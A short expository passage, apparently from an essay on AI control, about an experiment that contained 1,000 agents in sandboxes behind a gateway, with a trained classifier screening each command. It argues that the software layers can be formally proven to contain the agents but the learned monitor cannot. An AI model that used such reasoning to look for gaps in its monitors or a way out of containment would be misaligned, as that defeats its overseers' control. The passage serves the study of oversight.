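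The sandbox and gateway in Martin's experiment are natural candidates for this kind of proof. Each of the 1,000 agents worked in a sandbox, a sealed-off virtual machine, and could reach the outside only through a gateway that passed on its requests. The sandbox and gateway are ordinary software, so a proof that they leave the agents no other way out would not depend on what the agents had learned. A classifier also checked every command and file edit before it ran, but it is a trained model, so proving that it catches every dangerous command would raise the same problems as proving that an agent is honest.
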